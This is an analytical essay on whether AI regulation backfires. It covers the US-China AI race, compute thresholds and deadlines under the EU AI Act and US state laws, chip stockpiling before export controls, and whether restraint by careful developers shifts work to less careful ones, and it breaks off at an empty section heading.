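HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products, are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too. Switching to HFCs had a harmful side effect but did not backfire, even for the climate. A common HFC warms the planet roughly 1,400 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century, but the CFC it often replaced warms it more than 10,000 times as much. The Montreal Protocol also discouraged CFC production from moving to countries that had not joined by restricting trade in CFCs with them. When some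 factories later broke the ban on CFCs, scientists detected the gas in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Similarly, when leaded petrol was restricted, refiners needed another way to stop engines knocking. Some in the United States used more MTBE, a chemical that leaked from storage tanks and contaminated groundwater, and several states later banned it. But Americans' blood lead levels fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, a benefit much larger than the harm from polluted wells.

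### When substitution does harm, and what can be measured for AI

Substitution can do harm only if people still want what the restriction took away. Germans still needed electricity, while many Spanish train passengers seem to have stayed at home. There must also be an alternative, such as coal plants with spare capacity. The additional harm from that alternative must outweigh the harm avoided when some of the activity stops altogether, which is why the danger of coal matters so much.

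A bad substitution can continue when its harm is hard to see. Doctors can seldom trace a particular death to pollution from a particular power plant, whereas everyone can see a nuclear accident. Deschenes gives this as one reason 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. The use of CFCs was easier to correct because scientists could measure them in the air.

Researchers can measure some of this substitution in AI. A company that restricts a hosted model can count the requests it refuses and the customers who leave, and services that sell access to many companies' models can see where some of those customers go. Neither can see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. The availability of alternatives is easier to measure, because researchers can compare their prices and abilities on the day a rule begins. If a rule restricts training, researchers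 can estimate which other developers have enough chips to take over the work.

The relative danger of the alternative is much harder to measure. Millions of people breathe coal smoke every day, so epidemiologists can estimate deaths per TWh, but nobody has similar statistics for AI catastrophes. Researchers can test how often a model refuses dangerous requests or how easily users get round its safeguards, but a model that refuses half as often is not necessarily twice as dangerous. How many accidents a regulator sees also depends partly on which companies the law requires to report them. After a restriction, reported accidents could fall even if the work had moved to developers who report nothing.

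## Evidence on whether the United States and China race out of fear

If the spiral model fits the AI competition between the United States and China, officials and companies would cite the other country's progress as a reason to drop safeguards, and each side would speed up after the other moves and misjudge the other. By late 2026, American officials and companies were clearly citing China in this way. The evidence on speeding up and misjudgment is more mixed, and much of it would look the same if China were ambitious or if American companies simply disliked regulation.

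### China as an argument against safeguards

President Trump wrote at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that "global competitors" were racing to exploit AI, and he called American dominance a national security imperative. The plan's introduction, quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". In the plan, which AGORA's database of AI policies reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hindered AI, to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to review past investigations by the Federal Trade Commission. Trump had already cancelled President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.

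Companies had asked for much of this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), quotes the submissions they made while the White House was preparing the plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that a patchwork of state laws could undermine American leadership. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to build the ability to test any powerful model quickly. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could.

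Trump was still using the argument in September 2026. He agreed with President Xi Jinping on a system for reporting AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The argument that the United States must beat China does not always prevail. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended on those grounds. The Senate removed it, and California, New York and Illinois later adopted their laws on frontier AI. The Action Plan itself includes funding and orders for safety work, such as research on how AI models reach their answers and how to keep them under control.

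It is also doubtful that fear of China caused the deregulation. The order to repeal AI rules cites an earlier executive order, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", which applied to the whole government. An administration that was cutting rules everywhere would probably have cut AI rules anyway. The companies' motives are also unclear. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' private data, that restricting work such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Notes for his testimony contained a similar argument against breaking up Facebook, according to Abiri. A company that gives the same answer to questions about privacy, monopoly and AI safety may believe it, but the answer is weak evidence that fear drives its decisions.

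Dario Amodei's case is harder to dismiss as lobbying because he has asked for limits on his own industry. In 2023 he warned Congress that AI posed extremely serious threats to national security within two or three years. He also said pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In 2026 he called for a slowdown, but only as far as the lead over China allowed. Fear of a rival seems to have limited how much caution he would support, even though he took the danger seriously.

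There is less evidence about China. In 2023 Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI and then softened them, dropping requirements for blanket licensing and for accurate training data and output. Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous", and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued that lenient regulation could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. But the regulators kept the security assessments and the strict controls on political content. A government that only wanted to help a young industry would have made the same changes. Abiri acknowledges that he has to infer Beijing's motives from public statements.

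### Whether each side speeds up after the other moves

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making them, and it has tightened the rules several times since. Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips, renting computing power through cloud services and speeding up their own chip development, according to Abiri. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, had trained on H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. It reported spending about $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. The full cost of developing the model was probably much higher, but DeepSeek's engineers had learned to get more out of limited computing power. Some analysts concluded that the export controls were speeding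 up Chinese progress.

But China's ambition to lead in AI is older than the controls. In 2017 its government announced a plan for the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and in October 2018 Xi told senior officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. Chinese commentators also date American hostility to before 2022. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces it to Trump's first term, when the United States restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei in 2019. The United States had also briefly cut off another Chinese company, ZTE, from American parts in 2018. Xi's speech could therefore have been a reaction to American pressure, but the 2017 plan came before any of these measures.

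American export controls probably made China more determined to produce its own chips, but they also made it harder for Chinese developers to move quickly. In April 2025 Xi urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, executives named limited computing power and American controls as their main obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. The executives put American computing infrastructure at 10 to 100 times the size of China's. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

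The largest American steps came before the country reacted to DeepSeek, so that reaction is weaker evidence of a spiral than it first appears. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call. But the Republican Party had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, the next day. Two months before DeepSeek released R1, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

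DeepSeek seems to have affected what the United States wanted to build. In the Action Plan, the White House encouraged American open-weight models, which it said had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It also ordered tests of whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. This doesn't show that American companies trained models faster or tested them less because of DeepSeek. They were already competing hard with each other, and nobody knows how fast they would have gone without a Chinese rival.

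The quickest reaction on record concerns trade. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on chip exports to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless they had their headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls". But the retaliation under discussion was on minerals, and limiting gallium exports would not make Chinese AI development faster or less careful.

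### What each side believes about the other

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could afford to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks that many Americans are still living in the "DeepSeek shock". They know that Chinese models trail on tests, but suspect that China has some other advantage that will soon matter more. In an article for ChinaTalk, Qian examines several of these supposed advantages:

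| Supposed Chinese advantage | Qian's reply |
|---|---|
| Talented researchers are going home | Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 |
| China generates about twice as much electricity | Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese developers are short of chips, not power |
| Surveillance gives China more data | Companies on both sides train mostly on the same internet, where only about 1.1% of content is in Chinese |

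Surveillance also does not supply the specialised data needed for the later stages of training, which now take a much larger share of developers' computing power. Qian cites an estimate that these stages took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

Abiri also opposes racing, but he thinks the American lead is disappearing. He points to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He concludes that a lead is not worth sacrificing safety for, because it won't last. Qian, by contrast, points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and still shows China well behind. Part of the disagreement comes from the measures, since ordinary users may like two answers equally even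 when one model is much better at hard problems. Americans' fear of losing the lead is realistic if Abiri is right, even if racing is a poor response to it, and exaggerated if Qian is right.

Model rankings can suggest that China has nearly caught up with the United States or that it is further behind, depending on the date. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

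American leaders do not seem to be overestimating China's progress in AI as they overestimated Soviet missile strength during the missile gap. In June, *The Beijing Brief* (Hass, 2026) played clips in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States could not lose the "AI arms race". But more than a third of Americans saw China as the leader in AI, according to a Pew survey reported in July in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026). If senior officials are misjudging China, they are more likely to be wrong about its aims than about its progress.

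There is fairly good evidence that China is not trying to build superintelligence first. In August 2025 its government published the "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with a target of over 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Tristan Harris, an American critic of the technology industry, interviewed two China specialists, Selina Xu and Matt Sheehan. Xu said that Chinese companies were trying to make a profit, not to build AGI. Extracts from the interview on StationLM's *Your Undivided Attention* also include the argument that a government with only 5 million leading chips that wanted a Manhattan Project would not scatter them by telling local officials all over the country to put AI to use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

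This evidence is limited because China may not have freely chosen its focus on wide adoption. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the focus to both government policy and constraints on the industry. A country that cannot get enough chips to compete at the frontier may emphasise adoption because it is the best option left, and may change its strategy when it has more chips. Some Chinese companies also have larger aims than their government's plan suggests. DeepSeek, for example, says it wants to build AGI.

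Americans are often more confident about China's intentions than this uncertainty justifies. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host recalls policy discussions at a conference in Berkeley, some of them with technical staff from leading developers, that started from the assumption that "China will never slow down". If American companies and officials plan around that assumption, they have little reason to find out whether it is true.

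Chinese officials have stronger evidence for their claim that the United States wants to hold their country back. Export controls are meant to do that, and Amodei has written that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". American supporters of the controls say they are protecting themselves from an authoritarian government. Both claims can be true, so better information about American motives would not necessarily reassure Chinese officials.

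### Chip sales and summit talks

Some American decisions are hard to explain by fear. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but it was far more powerful than anything the company could then legally sell to China. A government that thought AI would decide who rules the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, after newer ones had replaced them. His administration was divided, however, which is easy to miss if the United States is treated as one frightened actor. Bessent was frustrated that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips, according to HeadTopics.

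China did not hurry to buy American chips. Video Highlight's *The U.S. and China Are Not In An A.I. Race*, a summary of a New York Times podcast, attributes this to China's long-term plan to develop its own. The Chinese government had good reason not to depend on American suppliers. In April 2025 the United States had suddenly restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules, and then allowed sales again a few months later.

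The September 2026 summit in Washington is the best evidence that fear has not prevented cooperation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks of advanced AI, which would meet by November. They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

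After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By late November, neither side had announced a major breakthrough or any measure that would slow the development of more powerful models. Trump gave his speech against global AI regulation at the Shenzhen gathering. He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

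A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is weak evidence that the race is easing, because neither government wants a computer to start a war and neither can easily check what the other's weapons do. After Biden and Xi made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024, export controls and Chinese chip development both continued. The incident channel is more useful because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it doesn't show that the race is easing either, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963.

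### The case for strength

The deterrence model can explain a lot of this. China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI before the United States restricted its chips, so American pressure cannot have created the ambition. When American companies made their best models widely available, Chinese developers took advantage. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. When the United States relaxed its chip controls, China kept trying to become independent of American suppliers. Chinese executives themselves say the controls worked, and the controls did not stop Xi from travelling to Washington or agreeing to the dialogue. On this reading the United States can negotiate because it is ahead, and a smaller lead would give Beijing less reason to compromise.

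This is a strong case for chip controls and for protecting models from distillation, but a much weaker one for dropping safeguards. A government can restrict a rival's chips without cancelling safety tests at home, and a larger lead would leave more time for those tests. The argument supports deregulation only if safety rules slow American developers enough to threaten the lead, and Abiri disputes that they do. The claim that China would exploit American restraint at the frontier is untested, because the United States has not yet slowed down as a matter of policy. Copying a competitor's product is ordinary commercial behaviour and does not show that a government wants to dominate the world.

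### Observations that fit both models and some that don't

Several of the most quoted facts about the AI race cannot distinguish the spiral model from the deterrence model.

| Observation | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Americans cite China as a reason to avoid safety rules | They fear a rival that may want only security | They are right not to let an ambitious rival catch up |
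| China developed its own chips faster after export controls | It was protecting itself from being cut off | It wanted to lead anyway, and the controls made that harder |
| China was slow to buy H200 chips | It feared another sudden ban | It wanted independence so that it could press ahead |
| The two governments agreed to talk | Both want to avoid a disaster | American strength brought Beijing to the table |

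China's 2017 AI plan slightly supports the deterrence model, although a country can want to lead an industry without wanting to dominate other countries. China's decision to spread scarce chips across its economy supports the spiral model more strongly, because a state seeking a decisive weapon would concentrate them. This evidence would be stronger if China had made the same choice with plenty of chips.

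Two of Trump's decisions fit neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model well. He cancelled Biden's executive order on AI before DeepSeek caused alarm, and he later let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. Domestic politics and money explain both decisions better than fear or deterrence does. The evidence is therefore stronger that fear of China keeps Americans from slowing down than that it makes them speed up. Fear can still add to accident risk this way, but less than a true spiral would.

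The best test of whether fear drives the race would be for the United States to give up something valuable in a way China could match, such as by accepting a limit on AI training that inspectors could verify. The H200 chip sales were a poor test because Nvidia and the US government both stood to profit from them, so Beijing could learn very little from them about American intentions.

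## How AI developers have responded to compute thresholds and deadlines

Whom AI safety laws cover depends on amounts of computing power and calendar dates. In other industries, firms have clustered just below regulatory thresholds and rushed to act before deadlines to face lighter rules. There is little evidence that AI developers have done the same. The clearest early action in AI was by Chinese companies, which bought chips before American export controls could cut off their supply.

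### What the laws cover and when

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Developers who break these rules can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

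According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer can argue that a model above this threshold isn't among the most advanced, but it must provide evidence and cannot rely on safeguards it has added. The Commission can also impose the duties that apply above the threshold on a model below it if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent, so a developer that stops just short of 10^25 can't be sure of avoiding them.

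The American state laws combine a higher compute threshold, 10^26 operations, with a revenue test. In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is harder to adjust than the size of one training run, because a company would have to give up sales to stay under the limit.

In July 2026 the EU changed several dates through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The table shows the main dates after that change.

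| Rule | Start | Treatment of what existed before |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| EU duty to mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
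| EU rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| California's frontier law | 1 January 2026 | Covers existing developers |
| New York's frontier law | 1 January 2027 | Covers existing developers |

The exemption for high-risk systems gives developers the strongest reason to hurry. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, much like the exemption for trucks built to an old pollution standard. The main limit is that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to the amended articles on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. But these rules mostly concern harms such as unfair hiring, so a rush to beat them would add little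 to the risk of catastrophe. The Omnibus left the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models unchanged.

### Why compute is an imperfect measure of danger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the best-known defence of these thresholds, argues that compute is the best available first filter because outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and developers cannot easily game it without getting a less capable model. Heim and Koessler don't recommend using compute alone to decide which precautions a developer must take.

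As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach a given ability. Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. It would then fall below even the EU threshold without its developer trying to avoid the rules. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gives better data and new model designs as reasons why ability can rise without more compute.

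Developers first pre-train a model on enormous quantities of data to give it general abilities, then improve its usefulness and particular skills in post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while usually using only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Because post-training used so little, they recommended in 2024 that thresholds count only pre-training compute. That advice was soon out of date, as developers found ways to use far more compute in post-training. The EU counts compute from both stages.

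Distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, also makes training compute a less reliable measure. The European Commission doesn't count the stronger model's training compute toward the weaker model's total, so the total understates the compute behind the weaker model's abilities. Training compute excludes the compute used to run a model after training. Given an hour, a model may solve a problem it would get wrong in a minute, and a user can run many copies at once.

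These are good reasons to expect some dangerous models below any fixed threshold, but much weaker reasons to expect the threshold to increase total risk, since most of these models would exist even without the threshold.

### Signs of bunching below a threshold

No published study seems to have tested whether developers deliberately keep models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. In principle, a researcher could look for an unusually large number of models just below each threshold, as economists did for French firms with just under 50 employees.

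There have been too few models to show clearly whether developers keep training runs just below compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models trained with more than 10^25 operations as of April 2025, and only two with more than 10^26. If a researcher expected four models in the band below a threshold and found seven, the result would prove little, because chance alone would produce seven or more about one time in nine. Responses to French labour rules that apply from 50 employees were easier to study because thousands of firms were close to that size.

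Most leading developers also keep their compute figures private. The Commission accepts developers' estimates if they are accurate to within 30%, and outsiders know less than the Commission does. A model with a reported total of 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. The shortage of models may ease, since the same forecast's median for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26.

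OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each full generation of its GPT models, but it probably trained GPT-5 with less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, explains the drop in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) without mentioning regulation, so it may not have been an attempt to avoid compute thresholds.

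Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods that let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train could match one that cost $200 million, with $2 million of post-training for each. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data than it had. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was a disaster from OpenAI's point of view.

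The timing of the laws is also evidence against OpenAI having made GPT-5 smaller to avoid regulation. Trump cancelled Biden's order, which had a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, in January 2025, and California did not adopt its law until late September, after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI might have expected such a law, but the California law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a frontier model. If GPT-4.5 had already passed 10^26, as seems likely, a smaller GPT-5 would not have exempted OpenAI.

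Epoch inferred its account from outside OpenAI and didn't examine regulation as a cause, so it cannot rule regulation out. The account does show that commercial and technical reasons are enough to explain the drop. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6 because the easy gains from post-training would run out. A company trying to stay below a threshold would keep its training runs small, so good estimates of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would help distinguish between the explanations.

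### Releases just before a deadline

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Models released before the duties began got two extra years to comply, and OpenAI could probably have launched GPT-5 a week earlier if it had badly wanted that time.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because releasing a model before the deadline brought little benefit. The Commission could not impose fines for another year. It also counts everything a developer builds from the same main pre-training run as one model. A developer with a model on the market before August 2025 could therefore keep improving it under the 2027 deadline without hurrying. It isn't public whether GPT-5 came from an older run.

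Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released leading models in the last seven weeks of 2025, just before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. But they had little reason to rush, because the law mostly applies to companies regardless of when they launch a model, and these companies already published safety reports of the kind it requires. Competition explains the timing better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, and GPT-5.2 followed within two weeks. A rush before New York's law will be just as hard to identify, because developers now release models so often that some will come out shortly before any date.

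### Stockpiling chips before export controls

In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, at a time when Chinese companies expected the United States to tighten its export controls. About $1 billion was for delivery that year of roughly 100,000 A800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and the other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024. The United States restricted the A800 in October 2023, so Nvidia probably never delivered much of the 2024 order.

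The same thing happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, just before the United States restricted them in April. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month and said the restriction had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion, so the size of the orders is a poor measure of how many chips reached China.

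Fear of a ban was probably not the only reason for these orders. Companies everywhere were buying AI chips in 2023, and DeepSeek's success in early 2025 increased Chinese demand for the H20. Nobody seems to have estimated how much smaller the orders would have been if Chinese companies had expected no new controls.

Sales of chip-making machines are even harder to interpret. The Netherlands began to require export licences for some advanced machines in September 2023, though its main manufacturer, ASML, could ship some under existing licences until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, which ASML said was because it was filling older orders. The share was 49% in the first quarter of 2024, after the deadline, which fits ASML's explanation better than a rush to beat it. Chinese buyers may also have feared further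 restrictions.

The chip orders are still the clearest case in AI of rushing to act before a rule takes effect. The buyers risked losing access to chips they needed, and they could act early just by spending money. A developer facing a safety law has less reason to rush, because it risks extra testing and paperwork, much of which it may already do. Acting early would also be harder, because it would take scarce computing power.

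Stockpiling made the controls less effective, but that doesn't mean the controls backfired. Buying a chip six months early doesn't make it more dangerous. Stockpiling would have raised total risk only if Chinese companies ended up with more computing power than they would have had without the controls, or used it less carefully. Neither seems likely, given how often Chinese executives complain about shortages.

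### Delayed and withheld releases

Companies can also respond to a rule by keeping a product out of the market it covers. The Centre for the Governance of AI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused this in its first ten months, but older EU laws have done so. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months later than in most of the world, after Ireland's data-protection regulator raised concerns. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next model that handles both images and text in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main dispute with regulators was over using Europeans' posts as training data.

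A delay in one region does little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would cross borders. If a company sells a model everywhere except Europe, an accident in its laboratory is just as likely, and people elsewhere can still misuse the model. Postponing the launch everywhere and using the time for testing would help more.

To avoid delaying launches, the Commission promised to take account of the difficulties of companies that had not previously sold a model with systemic risk in the EU. This leniency also reduced the incentive to release models before the deadline, but it weakened protection in the first year.

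### Designing rules that are harder to game

Lawmakers can use several criteria, instead of a single number, to decide whether a rule applies. The EU already does this, since it can cover models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones. Tests measure danger more directly, but developers can run them only after much of the training, so compute remains useful for deciding which models to test.

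A second remedy is to update the threshold, which is difficult because there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms make smaller models more capable, which favors lowering it, but as computing gets cheaper, a threshold that isn't raised would cover many small companies whose models pose little risk. The European Commission is responsible for changing the threshold when technical progress requires it, according to its *Article 51* page. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that dozens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to a change, although an internal note had made a review one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). According to MLex, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies,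 so an update can serve industrial policy as well as safety.

The EU also defines the most advanced models relative to others on the market, so a model can lose that status as newer ones overtake it. This keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will be less dangerous in 2028 only if defences have improved. A fixed standard of ability would avoid this problem. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that lawmakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

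Shorter notice gives companies less time to act before a rule takes effect. In October 2023 the United States planned to give chip sellers about 30 days' notice of its new controls, then told Nvidia to apply them at once. But the Chinese companies had placed their orders in August, before the rule was public, so short notice can't stop a rush that begins with rumours. Short notice also leaves careful companies less time to prepare. The European Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that technical standards were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates give companies certainty, but also at least 16 months to sell a first unit before the rules apply.

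Limiting grandfathering is the most direct remedy, because the exemption makes an early launch worthwhile. The reward for launching before a deadline is roughly the monthly cost of complying multiplied by the months of exemption. If the monthly cost is the same, a four-month exemption like the one for marking AI-generated content is worth a sixth as much as a 24-month one. Lawmakers can also delay costly requirements but impose cheap ones immediately, such as telling the regulator that a model exists. They could also give the most capable models no exemption from safety testing, since a model released the day before a law takes effect is as dangerous as the same model released the day after.

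## Whether restraint moves AI work to less careful developers

Even a rule that nobody games can raise risk if it holds back only careful developers. According to a common argument, if they stop or slow down, less careful developers take the lead and build the technology anyway. Restraint raises risk in this way only if it leads other developers to do more work or lets them reach dangerous abilities first, and if the harm they add outweighs the harm the restraint prevents.

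### The companies founded on the argument

OpenAI began with a version of this argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly go on developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in a lawsuit between them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the dilemma they faced. Not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. They hoped that a careful company could succeed commercially and make its rivals compete on safety.

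Each careful company founded for this reason is also another competitor. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, every developer races harder when there are more developers. A new company therefore has to improve its rivals' behaviour by more than its presence worsens it.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude the next year. By waiting, Anthropic may have lost the chance to influence how the race began. But OpenAI would probably have released ChatGPT anyway, so this was not a case of restraint moving work to another developer.

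In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company reasoned that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, where developers take the least care in several of the race models.

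Amodei's September call for a slowdown contained a similar limit. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Part of his worry is rival risk. Anthropic has argued that if authoritarian governments led in AI, they would shape its rules and automate repression. This differs from the claim that Chinese developers would cause more accidents, because those governments could do both with AI that worked perfectly.

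### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The first natural experiment on blocking an AI product took place in Italy. On 31 March 2023 the country's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed a significant rise in the use of tools to bypass the block.

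It is less certain that output fell during Italy's ban than that people got around it. In a later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones got slower at routine tasks.

When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, people who got round the block kept using ChatGPT, so their use was no more dangerous than before. They weakened the ban, but their evasion could not have moved them to a less careful developer. Few good substitutes existed then. Someone who loses access to a hosted model today can download an open-weight one, which nobody monitors, so the same amount of evasion could do more harm.

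### How far behind Chinese developers are

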